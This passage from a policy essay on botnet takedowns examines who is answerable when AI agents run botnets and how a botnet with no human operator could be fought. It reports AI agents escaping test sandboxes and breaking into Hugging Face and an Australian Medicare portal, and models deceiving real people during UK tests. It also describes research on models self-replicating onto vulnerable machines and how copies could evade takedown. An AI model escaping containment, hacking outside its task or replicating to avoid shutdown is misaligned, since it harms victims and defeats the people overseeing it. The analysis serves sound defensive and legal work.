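| Kelihos, 2017 | Yes | No |
| Dridex (Evil Corp), 2019 | No | The gang gave up the botnet and used new ransomware |
| Trickbot, 2020 | No | Yes, within weeks |
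| Emotet, 2021 | No, but two others were | Yes, after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | No | Yes, within four months |
| KimWolf, March 2026 | Not at the time | Yes, within months |
| StealC, June 2026 | No | Yes, within months |
| Sality, August 2026 | No | Too early to judge |

At first sight, the table is strong evidence that arrests make takedowns last. Leaving out Sality, Dyre (because of the doubt about its leader) and Dridex (because the main measure in 2019 was sanctions), eight botnets remain. Police arrested the leaders of two of them, and both stayed down, compared with one of the other six.

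But eight cases are very few, and one more could change the result considerably. If three of the eight were going to stay down whatever happened to their leaders, both arrests would fall among those three by chance about 11% of the time.

Police also arrest the easiest targets. Pyotr Levashov was easier to catch than most operators because he travelled, and his botnet was easier to end because it depended on him. Trickbot's leader apparently stayed in Russia, and its managers might have kept it going without him.

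Factors other than the arrests may also have affected whether the botnets returned. Investigators began taking over Kelihos the day after they caught Levashov, so we can't tell from the table how much of the effect came from his arrest and how much from the takeover. Emotet's return depended on help from another botnet. The botnets have also had different amounts of time to return. Kelihos has stayed down for nine years, while StealC had only months to come back.

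Takedowns without arrests probably look less effective than they are, because police and journalists write more about botnets that come back than about those that never recover from losing their servers.

Comparing the same operator at different times avoids some of these problems. Levashov rebuilt after every takedown until his arrest, which suggests that the arrest mattered. Bogachev remained free throughout, and he recovered from the earlier attempts but not from the one in 2014, which suggests that a thorough takedown can be enough without an arrest.

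A stronger test would use chance differences in where operators travel. Some operators under sealed charges happen to visit a country that extradites, while others stay at home. Researchers could compare what happened to the two groups' botnets, allowing for the size of each crew and how completely police had seized its servers. Prosecutors would need to open their files to researchers, including those on suspects who never travelled.

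## Who is answerable when an AI runs the botnet

People use "rogue AI" for three different situations. A criminal may send out an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A company's own agent may break into other people's computers without anyone at the company telling it to. Or an AI may keep itself running with no one in charge, finding its own money and computing power.

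A rogue AI, in the strict sense, acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control, so an agent that obeys a criminal isn't rogue. The distinction matters to the police because it determines whether they should look for a person, a company or neither.

### When a criminal sends the agent

In October 2026 a malicious AI agent was searching the internet for exposed AI models and recruiting them to mine cryptocurrency, as Fadilpašić reports in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026). In effect, it was building a botnet out of other people's models. The agent was probably doing what its owner wanted, since mining pays into a wallet and somebody presumably holds the keys, although the headline calls it "rogue". As of early December 2026, no arrest or named suspect appears to be public.

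Furze's *Rogue AI* gives a similar example of "rogue" agents, in which a swarm of open-source agents took 2,500 personnel records from an Asia-Pacific government. If someone sent the swarm, this was ordinary data theft with a new tool.

Under long-established law, someone who commits a crime through a tool, or through another person who doesn't understand what is happening, is as guilty as if he had done it himself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. He argued that he hadn't meant to cause damage, but a US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. Likewise, a criminal who sends an AI agent to break into computers is still to blame even if the agent chose the victims.

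Arresting the owner of an AI agent that runs a botnet might achieve less than arresting Pyotr Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, because the agent could keep renting servers and dealing with customers while its owner is in jail. To stop the agent, the police would need the owner's passwords and control of the agent's accounts. An agent could also take over the tedious upkeep that drives many people out of cybercrime.

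An operator who uses an AI agent may leave more damaging evidence than one who works with a human partner. His instructions to the agent are a written record of what he intended, stored either on his own devices or with the company that supplies the model. This probably does little to deter operators, since one in Moscow is no more likely to be arrested than before.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

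In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI was testing the models internally in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed to complete a task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI's employees had not directed this and didn't know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

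Commentators disagree about whether the models went rogue. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom disputes an article that denied it and calls the incident the clearest warning so far of catastrophically dangerous AI. One could argue that the models were only pursuing their assigned task by means nobody had approved. But a court wouldn't have to settle this, because it would ask what people at OpenAI knew and did.

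OpenAI said in its own report that it saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the test continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). That is good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

It is much weaker evidence of the crime of hacking. The main US hacking law punishes intentional access to a computer, and even its offences for reckless damage require that intent. Morris sent his worm to break into computers, while OpenAI's staff ran a test they thought was closed. Legal experts told Tucker that a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because the attacks were autonomous and there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks.

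*Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* (mortoray, 2026), a blog post by a programmer, argues that the companies had criminal intent because the break-ins followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices. That goes further than most courts would. Foreseeing that something might happen is normally a sign of recklessness or negligence, and people can be reckless about a result they would hate. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a more promising comparison. A tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even though he didn't want it to hurt anyone.

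By October, California's attorney general had opened an inquiry, but prosecutors had filed no criminal charges, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, had introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law. European regulators may have even weaker legal grounds to act, since Constantin reports that the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

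### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or set up continuing access.

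OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed the Australian government at an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

OpenAI had identified itself as the company responsible, so nobody had to track down a suspect. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australia's parliament and described new safety measures. Some experts wanted more than an apology, as the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) shows.

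The Australian government had said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). It now appears that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

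The main consequence may be new law. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company develops an AI model that causes harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Such an offence would remove the problem of intent, because prosecutors would argue about the company's precautions instead. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to explain its precautions before the Medicare breach, because its staff had seen models escape a sandbox about three weeks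 earlier, though apparently in a different test.

The responsible company isn't always obvious. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people and organisations while the institute was testing them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models had tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. The developers had built the models, but the institute was running them, so a law that applies only to developers would not cover whoever set up the test.

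### What penalties can do to a company

A court can order a company to switch off its agent, though it can't jail the company. As long as the agent runs on the company's computers, it is easier to stop than a human operator.

Companies should also be easier to deter than people like Levashov, because they have known addresses, large assets and customers to lose. But Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it would be unfair to an executive who had taken sensible precautions, and prosecutors would still have to prove who made which decision.

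Getting evidence is the harder problem, because a company that expects prosecution has a reason to search its records less thoroughly or to say nothing. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. The Australian review recommended considering mandatory reporting and protections for developers who disclose incidents. The two measures are compatible if the law punishes a company more severely for concealing an incident than for an incident it reports promptly. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

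### An AI with nobody in charge

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI that keeps itself running without anyone in charge. Researchers increasingly find the idea plausible, however, according to the Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that none exists. Investigators who find a botnet assume that a person runs it, and so far they have had good reason to. If nobody ever identifies an owner for October's mining agent, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the owner hid successfully or the agent had no owner.

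#### Could it be deterred?

A threat deters only someone who knows about it and would be worse off if it were carried out. Suppose that an AI with goals of its own would gain *G* from a crime and lose *L* if the authorities deleted it. They delete it with probability *p* if it commits the crime and *q* if it doesn't. It does better by obeying the law only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*.

For a human, *q* is close to zero, because police seldom jail people who haven't committed a crime. But governments would probably try to delete an AI that had escaped control even if it had harmed nobody. Then *q* could be almost as high as *p*, and the threat would have little effect. Copying weakens the threat further by lowering *L*, since losing one of many copies might barely set back the AI's goals.

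*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, models humans and a capable AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Threats do little to deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down or alter its goals. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs gain from cooperating and have something to lose.

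This could work only for an AI that has fairly stable goals and weighs the consequences of its actions. It also suits an AI that still works for a company better than one that already runs a botnet. An AI already running a botnet would need something like an amnesty before it had any reason to stop, and lawful property would help it buy more computing power.

#### Could it be punished?

Legal scholars have argued for years about punishing AI. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, proposed in 2010 that an AI could itself be criminally liable if it carried out the act and had the mental state the offence requires. He thought courts could adapt ordinary sentences by replacing execution with deletion and prison with a period out of use.

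Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argued in 2016 that this misunderstands punishment, because to punish someone is to blame them, and a machine that can't reflect on its own past conduct can't be blamed. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a more practical objection in 2017, arguing that if the law treated AIs as persons, the people behind them could shift liability onto a defendant with no money.

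Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch took a middle position in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They thought the usual philosophical objections to punishing AI could be answered, but that the drawbacks of doing so would outweigh the benefits. They preferred new offences for people who design, test or operate AI carelessly, and Australia seems to be heading in roughly that direction. Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, likewise starts from the fact that AI has no legal personality and asks which humans should answer for what it does.

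Abbott and Sarch's conclusion seems right for a botnet. The police can already delete malware without convicting it, so trying the AI would add little, except possibly to give the people around it an excuse.

#### What would incapacitation mean?

Jailing Levashov worked because he was a single person. Deleting one copy of an AI is more like seizing one server, since other copies may still be running. To stop the AI completely, authorities would have to shut down every running copy and make sure nobody could restart it from a saved file, and no one could be certain they had succeeded.

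A more useful measure of a takedown is how many copies of the AI can still command infected machines, spend money or copy themselves. A copy that sits on a disk with no way to run is harmless. If the AI runs on a model that anyone can download, trying to delete every copy of the model would be hopeless and mostly pointless, since nearly all of them belong to people who use them for other things. The police would have to target the agent running the botnet, including its instructions, memory and accounts.

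Capturing a copy of the AI could produce better evidence than arresting a human operator. Investigators could read the copy's records, which might include the passwords that other copies use. They could also run it repeatedly in isolation to see how it behaves. It might mislead them, as a human suspect might, but they could restart it from the same saved state and compare its answers.

### Developers, hosts and paid helpers

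Even if nobody controls the AI, people built it, and people rent it computers or do tasks for it. The nearest precedent is probably Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its core programs ran on a blockchain, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop them.

The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the law didn't let the Treasury block the unchangeable programs, because nobody owned them and so they weren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

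Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges. These cases show that giving up control of a program doesn't protect its developers. But prosecutors said that both men had kept profiting from a service they knew criminals were using. A developer whose AI escaped and earned them nothing would be much harder to convict.

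A civil suit is more promising, since the victim doesn't have to prove intent. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Weil would also add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The Hugging Face incident might be such a case.

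Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, takes nearly the opposite view of lawsuits. In 2025 he proposed that developers who meet standards set by private, government-licensed bodies be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of models. He thinks judges and juries deciding case by case would produce unpredictable rules. His argument is stronger when a criminal chose to misuse a model than when an agent escaped from the developer's own test, with no customer involved.

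The EU has partly adopted strict liability. A revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defects in products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive would help few botnet victims, because it doesn't cover companies' losses and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

A host's liability depends mostly on what it knows. In the EU, a hosting company generally isn't liable for illegal material on its servers unless it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. The US Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that a company isn't liable for helping terrorists merely because they use an ordinary service it offers to the public. So a data centre that unknowingly rents a machine to an AI would probably owe victims nothing. A warning can expose the host to liability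 if it then fails to act, so prompt warnings are useful even when no prosecution is likely.

The law has a gap that could protect paid helpers, who otherwise look like the easiest people to prosecute. A helper is normally an accomplice to someone else's crime. If an AI isn't a person, its break-in may not be a crime, and a defence lawyer could argue that there was nothing to assist and no criminal proceeds to launder. Under US federal law, a conspiracy also needs at least two people who really agree. Prosecutors could still charge a helper for what he did himself, such as opening bank accounts with false documents. Many helpers, like some money mules, wouldn't know what they were working for.

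### Would it need a safe harbor?

An AI has no use for a Russian operator's protection from extradition and prison, because no court would extradite a program or jail one.

An AI's hardware is always in some country, though, as are the companies that host it and the people who help it. German police can seize a server in Frankfurt, but they need the Russian authorities to act against one in Moscow. A safe harbor for an AI would therefore be a place where nobody seizes its servers. The AI could keep copies in several such places at once, whereas a human operator can only be in one. It could also do without a safe harbor for a time by moving between countries faster than their courts can cooperate.

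A government might have selfish reasons to leave an AI botnet operator alone. The AI might spare local victims, pay its hosting bills or steal files that interest the intelligence services. But a state has less hold over an AI than over a man like Mikhail Matveev, whom it can arrest and keep on bail. Its main threat would be to switch off the AI's servers, and copies abroad would weaken that threat. A cautious government might see the AI as a greater danger to itself than to its rivals.

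The legal gap that benefits paid helpers could also slow cooperation between friendly states. Police usually ask another country to seize a server as part of a criminal investigation. They can open an investigation without knowing who the suspect is, and would reasonably assume that a human suspect exists. If they later proved that no human was involved, a strict judge might ask what crime they were investigating. Governments could close this gap fairly easily by letting courts order the seizure of a computer because of the harm it is doing, whoever or whatever controls it.

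## Taking down a botnet that has no human operator

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He started from the July break-in at Hugging Face and considered a swarm more capable than OpenAI's but just as prone to attacking targets nobody had chosen. He did not predict that such a swarm would appear.

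A month later, two Anthropic researchers made a narrower claim and tested parts of it. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) said small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Such a botnet would have no central point to shut off, though the researchers thought it might take days to double in size.

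### What the doubters say

Many security experts rejected Amodei's forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects several of their objections. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. The internet consists of many separate networks built on different technologies, so no single attack would work on all of them. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that its supporters don't explain how it would happen. Sabin also points out that the agents in the Hugging Face case were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters turned off, which makes them a poor guide to how ordinary agents behave.

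Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic benefits when people believe its products are powerful. But Amodei was also asking governments to slow down his own industry, which would presumably cost Anthropic money, so we can't infer much from its motives about whether it exaggerated.

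Other experts took the warnings more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by a worm that could improvise ways into new devices. Jack Nelson of Ivanti told Sabin that even an imperfect swarm could do a lot of damage, because thousands of agents would be making adequate decisions very quickly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said only that the probability isn't zero and that nobody yet knows what it is.

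An AI botnet could do serious harm without controlling "the entire internet," which is the weakest part of Amodei's forecast. A much smaller one is more plausible. People have already hijacked millions of badly secured devices, including the TV boxes that KimWolf infected, so an AI wouldn't need to find a new kind of target.

### Can models copy themselves and keep running?

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an AI would need to master to spread on its own. The tasks covered getting money and computers, stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it there. The researchers found that the models did not pose a credible threat at that time, but could do many of the tasks and were improving fast.

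In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had models break into vulnerable computers on a network and set up a working copy of an AI agent there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for the older Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from zero for GPT-5.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than copying themselves, because their own weights are secret. A fairly small version of Qwen, running on a single data-centre chip, did copy itself in 33% of attempts, and a successful copy could then make others.

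Palisade Research measured how often an AI model could get onto a vulnerable computer. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports the group's warning that soon nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't show that, because a copy that gets onto a computer may not last long once someone starts looking for it.

A botnet with no human operator also has to find the computing power to keep running. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere have built a prototype worm that runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it infects. The worm doesn't have to rent computing power, but it needs to infect computers with powerful processors.

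Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI models could run on weaker hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of device. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. Only GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole process. However, Anthropic had simplified the tests and removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's conclusion that the experiment had revealed significant obstacles.

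Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. That is an extrapolation, though small models have improved quickly for several years.

The most important disagreement is about model size. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in September that an AI takeover of the internet was unrealistic because the smartest models need massive data centres, and few places could host them. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably attract attention. Both objections are strong for the largest models but weaker for a model of 30 billion parameters, which takes up about 60 gigabytes at ordinary precision and perhaps a quarter of that when compressed.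 Even compressed, such a model is more than a hundred thousand times larger than the Mirai malware.

How hard it is to take down an AI-run botnet would depend partly on how the AI organised it. The AI could run a capable model on a few data-centre machines and send orders to ordinary malware everywhere else. The police would then have something much like a command-and-control server to seize. It could instead run small models on the infected devices themselves, which would leave no central server. Each copy would be less capable, though, so for now a botnet that is hard to switch off would probably also be fairly clumsy.

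### Which takedown steps would still work

#### Mapping the network

Investigators can map a botnet whether or not a person is in charge. An AI could change its malware and relays more often than a human crew, so any map would go out of date sooner. But a device that downloads several gigabytes and then runs its processor at full load is easier to spot than one with a small piece of malware.

#### Identifying who is responsible

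Investigators usually identify human botnet operators through mistakes that connect the botnet to their private lives, such as logging in from home or using an email account that they also use for personal errands. An AI has no private life, so investigators would lose their best source of leads.

Investigators could still identify the model, the accounts used to pay for its computers and the companies that host it. They would also have to keep looking for a human owner for a long time, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

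#### Getting court orders

A US judge can issue a warrant for a server without knowing who rents it, so investigators could begin as they do now. Civil suits are less certain to work. Microsoft sued "John Does" over StealC on the assumption that real people were behind the malware. If everyone agreed that no such people existed, a judge might question whether the suit had a defendant. A suit against the property itself, as in civil forfeiture, would avoid this problem.

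#### Seizing servers and domains

Seizing a botnet's servers and domains depends on hosting companies, domain registries and cooperative courts. It would work just as well against an AI, and perhaps better if the only copies capable of running the botnet were on the seized machines, because a human operator keeps his skills when he loses his servers. Pyotr Levashov, for example, built Kelihos after losing Waledac.

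Police would probably have to act faster, though. Some booters came back within a day of losing their domains, and an AI with money and spare accounts might need only minutes. Raids every six months, like Operation Endgame's, would achieve little against it. The Dutch police's method of removing StealC servers as they appear is a better model.

#### Redirecting, cleaning and patching

A sinkhole works because infected machines receive commands from somewhere else. If an AI ran the botnet from a few servers, defenders could redirect the machines as they did with Sality. But if each device ran its own model and selected its own actions, redirecting its traffic might isolate it from the others but wouldn't necessarily stop it from attacking.

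Removing the malware would then be essential. The FBI could uninstall Qakbot remotely because Qakbot accepted new files through its control network. An AI might build a botnet with no such opening, in which case defenders would need help from internet providers, device makers or device owners. They might not have to clean every device. Anthropic split some of its models across several devices, and if a real botnet did the same, removing one device could stop a whole group until the AI replaced it.

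Patching repairs the flaw that let the malware in. It works whether or not a human runs the botnet, and unlike just removing the malware, it stops the same malware from coming straight back. But many cheap TV boxes and cameras never receive updates, so an internet provider may have to block them, or the owner may have to throw them away.

#### Arrest and plea bargains

With no human operator, police have nobody to jail, and prosecutors have nobody to offer a shorter sentence in return for information.

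Investigators could still get some of the evidence by studying a captured copy of the AI. They could also arrest and bargain with people who knowingly worked for it. But arresting a helper wouldn't stop the AI from running the botnet, and a helper who had only received messages and payments might know very little.

#### Exposure and sanctions

Governments published the legal name of LockBit's Dmitry Khoroshev, but an AI has no legal name to publish. If the AI had customers, police could still damage its business by taking over its sales site or showing that they had read its messages, as they did with LockBit. Its customers would then have the same reasons to leave as LockBit's did.

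In the US, the Tornado Cash ruling suggests that the Treasury can't simply sanction a program that nobody owns. It could sanction a helper or a host, but a victim who paid the AI directly might not be breaking the law. A general ban on ransom payments would cover such payments without naming anybody. In 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies from paying ransoms, though the objection about hospitals without working backups also applies to such a ban.

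#### Freezing the money

Civil forfeiture doesn't require a defendant, and exchanges can refuse flagged coins no matter who owns them. Losing money might even harm an AI more than it harms a human operator. Rustam Gallyamov, Qakbot's alleged leader, who lives in Moscow, can presumably still pay his rent after losing millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, while an AI that can't pay for its data-centre machines stops running on them. An AI that ran entirely on hijacked devices would have no such bills.

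#### Checking the result

Evaluators of a takedown learn a lot by following a crew to its next project, as they followed Evil Corp from Dridex to LockBit. An AI might leave no such trail if its copies share no names or habits, so evaluators would have to rely on counts of infected machines and active servers. They would also have to keep counting for longer than they do now, because a saved copy of the AI could restart years later.

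### An AI's strengths and weaknesses as an operator

US authorities caught Levashov because he took his family to Barcelona. An AI never travels to a country that would arrest it.

An AI also has no human colleagues to quarrel with, and such quarrels have helped the police a great deal. The split between Maksim Yakubets and Igor Turashev weakened Evil Corp before any sanctions did, and the Conti leaks gave investigators years of private messages. Copies of one AI would probably cooperate more reliably than human criminals do, though copies with different memories and tasks might come to compete for the same machines.

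Finally, an AI wouldn't retire. A takedown that makes the work more tedious can lead a human operator to quit, but it would only make an AI use more computing time.

Despite these advantages, an AI has to keep a model running somewhere at all times, and if it loses its last suitable computer, it stops until someone or something restarts it. A human operator needs almost no computing power of his own, and Levashov could have run Kelihos from a laptop. Copies of the same model are also likely to share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on thousands. An AI also has no equivalent of Eduard Benderskiy, the former FSB officer who allegedly protected Evil Corp, unless a government decides that the AI is useful.

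Which side has the advantage depends heavily on how good small models become. As long as only large models can run a botnet well, defenders can concentrate on data centres. If a model on a TV box could do the same work, most of the AI's weaknesses would matter much less.

### How fast defenders would have to clean

Cutting off Qakbot's operators nearly stopped new infections, because the operators sent the spam that spread the malware. After that, any amount of cleaning made the botnet smaller. A botnet that spreads by itself keeps infecting machines during the cleanup, so it shrinks only if defenders clean machines faster than it infects them.

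Suppose that each day the infected machines infect new ones equal to a share *r* of their number, and defenders clean a share *c*. If *N* machines are infected today, tomorrow's number is

*N* × (1 + *r* − *c*).

The botnet shrinks only if *c* is larger than *r*. The table starts with 100,000 infected machines and assumes that *r* is 15%, so without cleaning the botnet would double about every five days. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, although Zhou and Freeman also expect a doubling time measured in days.

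| Assumed situation | New infections per day | Cleaned per day | Machines after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cleaning | 15% | 10% | about 432,000 |
| Fast cleaning | 15% | 20% | about 21,500 |
| Slow cleaning, after patching has halved the spread | 7.5% | 10% | about 46,800 |

In the fast-cleaning case, the defenders remove almost four-fifths of the botnet in a month. If they then stop, it grows back to 100,000 machines in about 11 days.

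A single large operation does little better. Cleaning 90% of the machines in one day would set the botnet back by about 17 days, and cleaning 99% by about 33. Patching helps more because it permanently lowers *r*. In the table, patching lets defenders win at a cleaning rate that would otherwise be too low.

The assumed cleaning rates are ambitious. GameOver Zeus infections fell by 31% in roughly the first six weeks after the takedown, or a little under 1% a day, when defenders relied mainly on owners and internet providers. At that rate, defenders could keep up with an AI botnet only if it took more than two months to double.

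The formula assumes a constant rate of spread, which makes it too pessimistic because a real botnet slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines. It also assumes that defenders can find every infected machine and that the AI doesn't change its methods in response, which makes it too optimistic.

### Cutting off computing power and accounts

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, thinks an AI's need for computing power gives defenders an advantage they have never had against a botnet. He told Sabin that a company selling access to a model can watch what customers do with it and cut them off. Someone who uses a downloaded model avoids that monitoring but still has to pay for computers to run it on.

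Governments could strengthen this control by making data centres check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. An AI has no identity documents, so it would have to forge them, steal an account or hire somebody who has real documents.

Criminals already do all of these things. Microsoft has sued people who allegedly opened hundreds of fraudulent accounts with it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press that an AI might also run on computers whose paying customers don't know it is there. Identity checks wouldn't prevent that, and a bulletproof host in Russia wouldn't carry them out. The checks also impose costs and a loss of privacy on millions of honest customers.

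Still, this is probably the best substitute for arrest as long as running a botnet well takes a large model. It would do little against Zhou and Freeman's small models on hijacked devices, because those models wouldn't need an account with anyone.

### Standing authority to clean machines

The FBI asked a judge for permission before it removed Qakbot. Each new operation needs a new application. At the growth rate assumed above, a botnet would grow to more than two and a half times its size if the paperwork took a week. A legislature could instead give an agency standing authority to remove a particular AI's malware anywhere in the country, for a limited time and under a court's supervision.

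Japan has gone some way in this direction. A law it passed in May 2025 lets the police, and in serious cases the military, enter and disable computers used in major cyberattacks, normally with the approval of an independent panel.

The main objection to such a power is that it lets officials change software on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. A faulty uninstaller could disable a hospital's equipment. An AI that kept rewriting its malware would make this problem worse, because an order limited to one program would soon be useless, and an order covering anything the AI might install would give officials very wide discretion. Publishing each uninstaller's fingerprint, as the Justice Department did with Qakbot, and compensating people for damage would help. The power would also apply only within the country that granted it, and cleaning a computer elsewhere without the local government's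 permission could start a dispute.

An authority limited to blocking infected devices at the internet provider would be less intrusive. It would leave the owner's files alone, but a block could still cut off somebody's medical monitor or alarm system.

### Cooperation with rival states

Thickstun said that if models could copy themselves onto other systems, defenders would shut the AI down in one place while it reappeared in Russia, where they couldn't reach it. Removing it completely would therefore require help from governments that now shelter human operators.

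Those governments might have better reasons to help take down such a botnet than to help catch a man like Yakubets. A Russian operator can avoid Russian victims and do favours for the FSB, while an AI outside anyone's control might do neither. Russia would also not have to extradite a citizen, which its constitution forbids.

Amodei's plan includes coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments on the pace of AI development. He accepts that it would be hard to verify the other side's compliance. A promise to shut down infected servers would be much easier to check, because defenders can see from abroad whether a server still responds.

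Cooperation between rival states against such a botnet might not work in a crisis. Each side would have to tell the other which flaws the AI was using, and spies on the other side could then use them too. A government could also pass off its own hacking operation as the work of a rogue AI. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a hotline for serious computer incidents, but by 2022 a Russian official was saying that the Americans had closed the channel for discussing cybercrime. The UN convention against cybercrime would create a network of contact points available around the clock, but it isn't in force, and the United States hasn't signed it.

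### RAND's last resorts

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, a government might consider measures that would be absurd against an ordinary botnet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three that a state could in principle use quickly and without anyone's agreement: releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy electronics. None of them is a reliable solution, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

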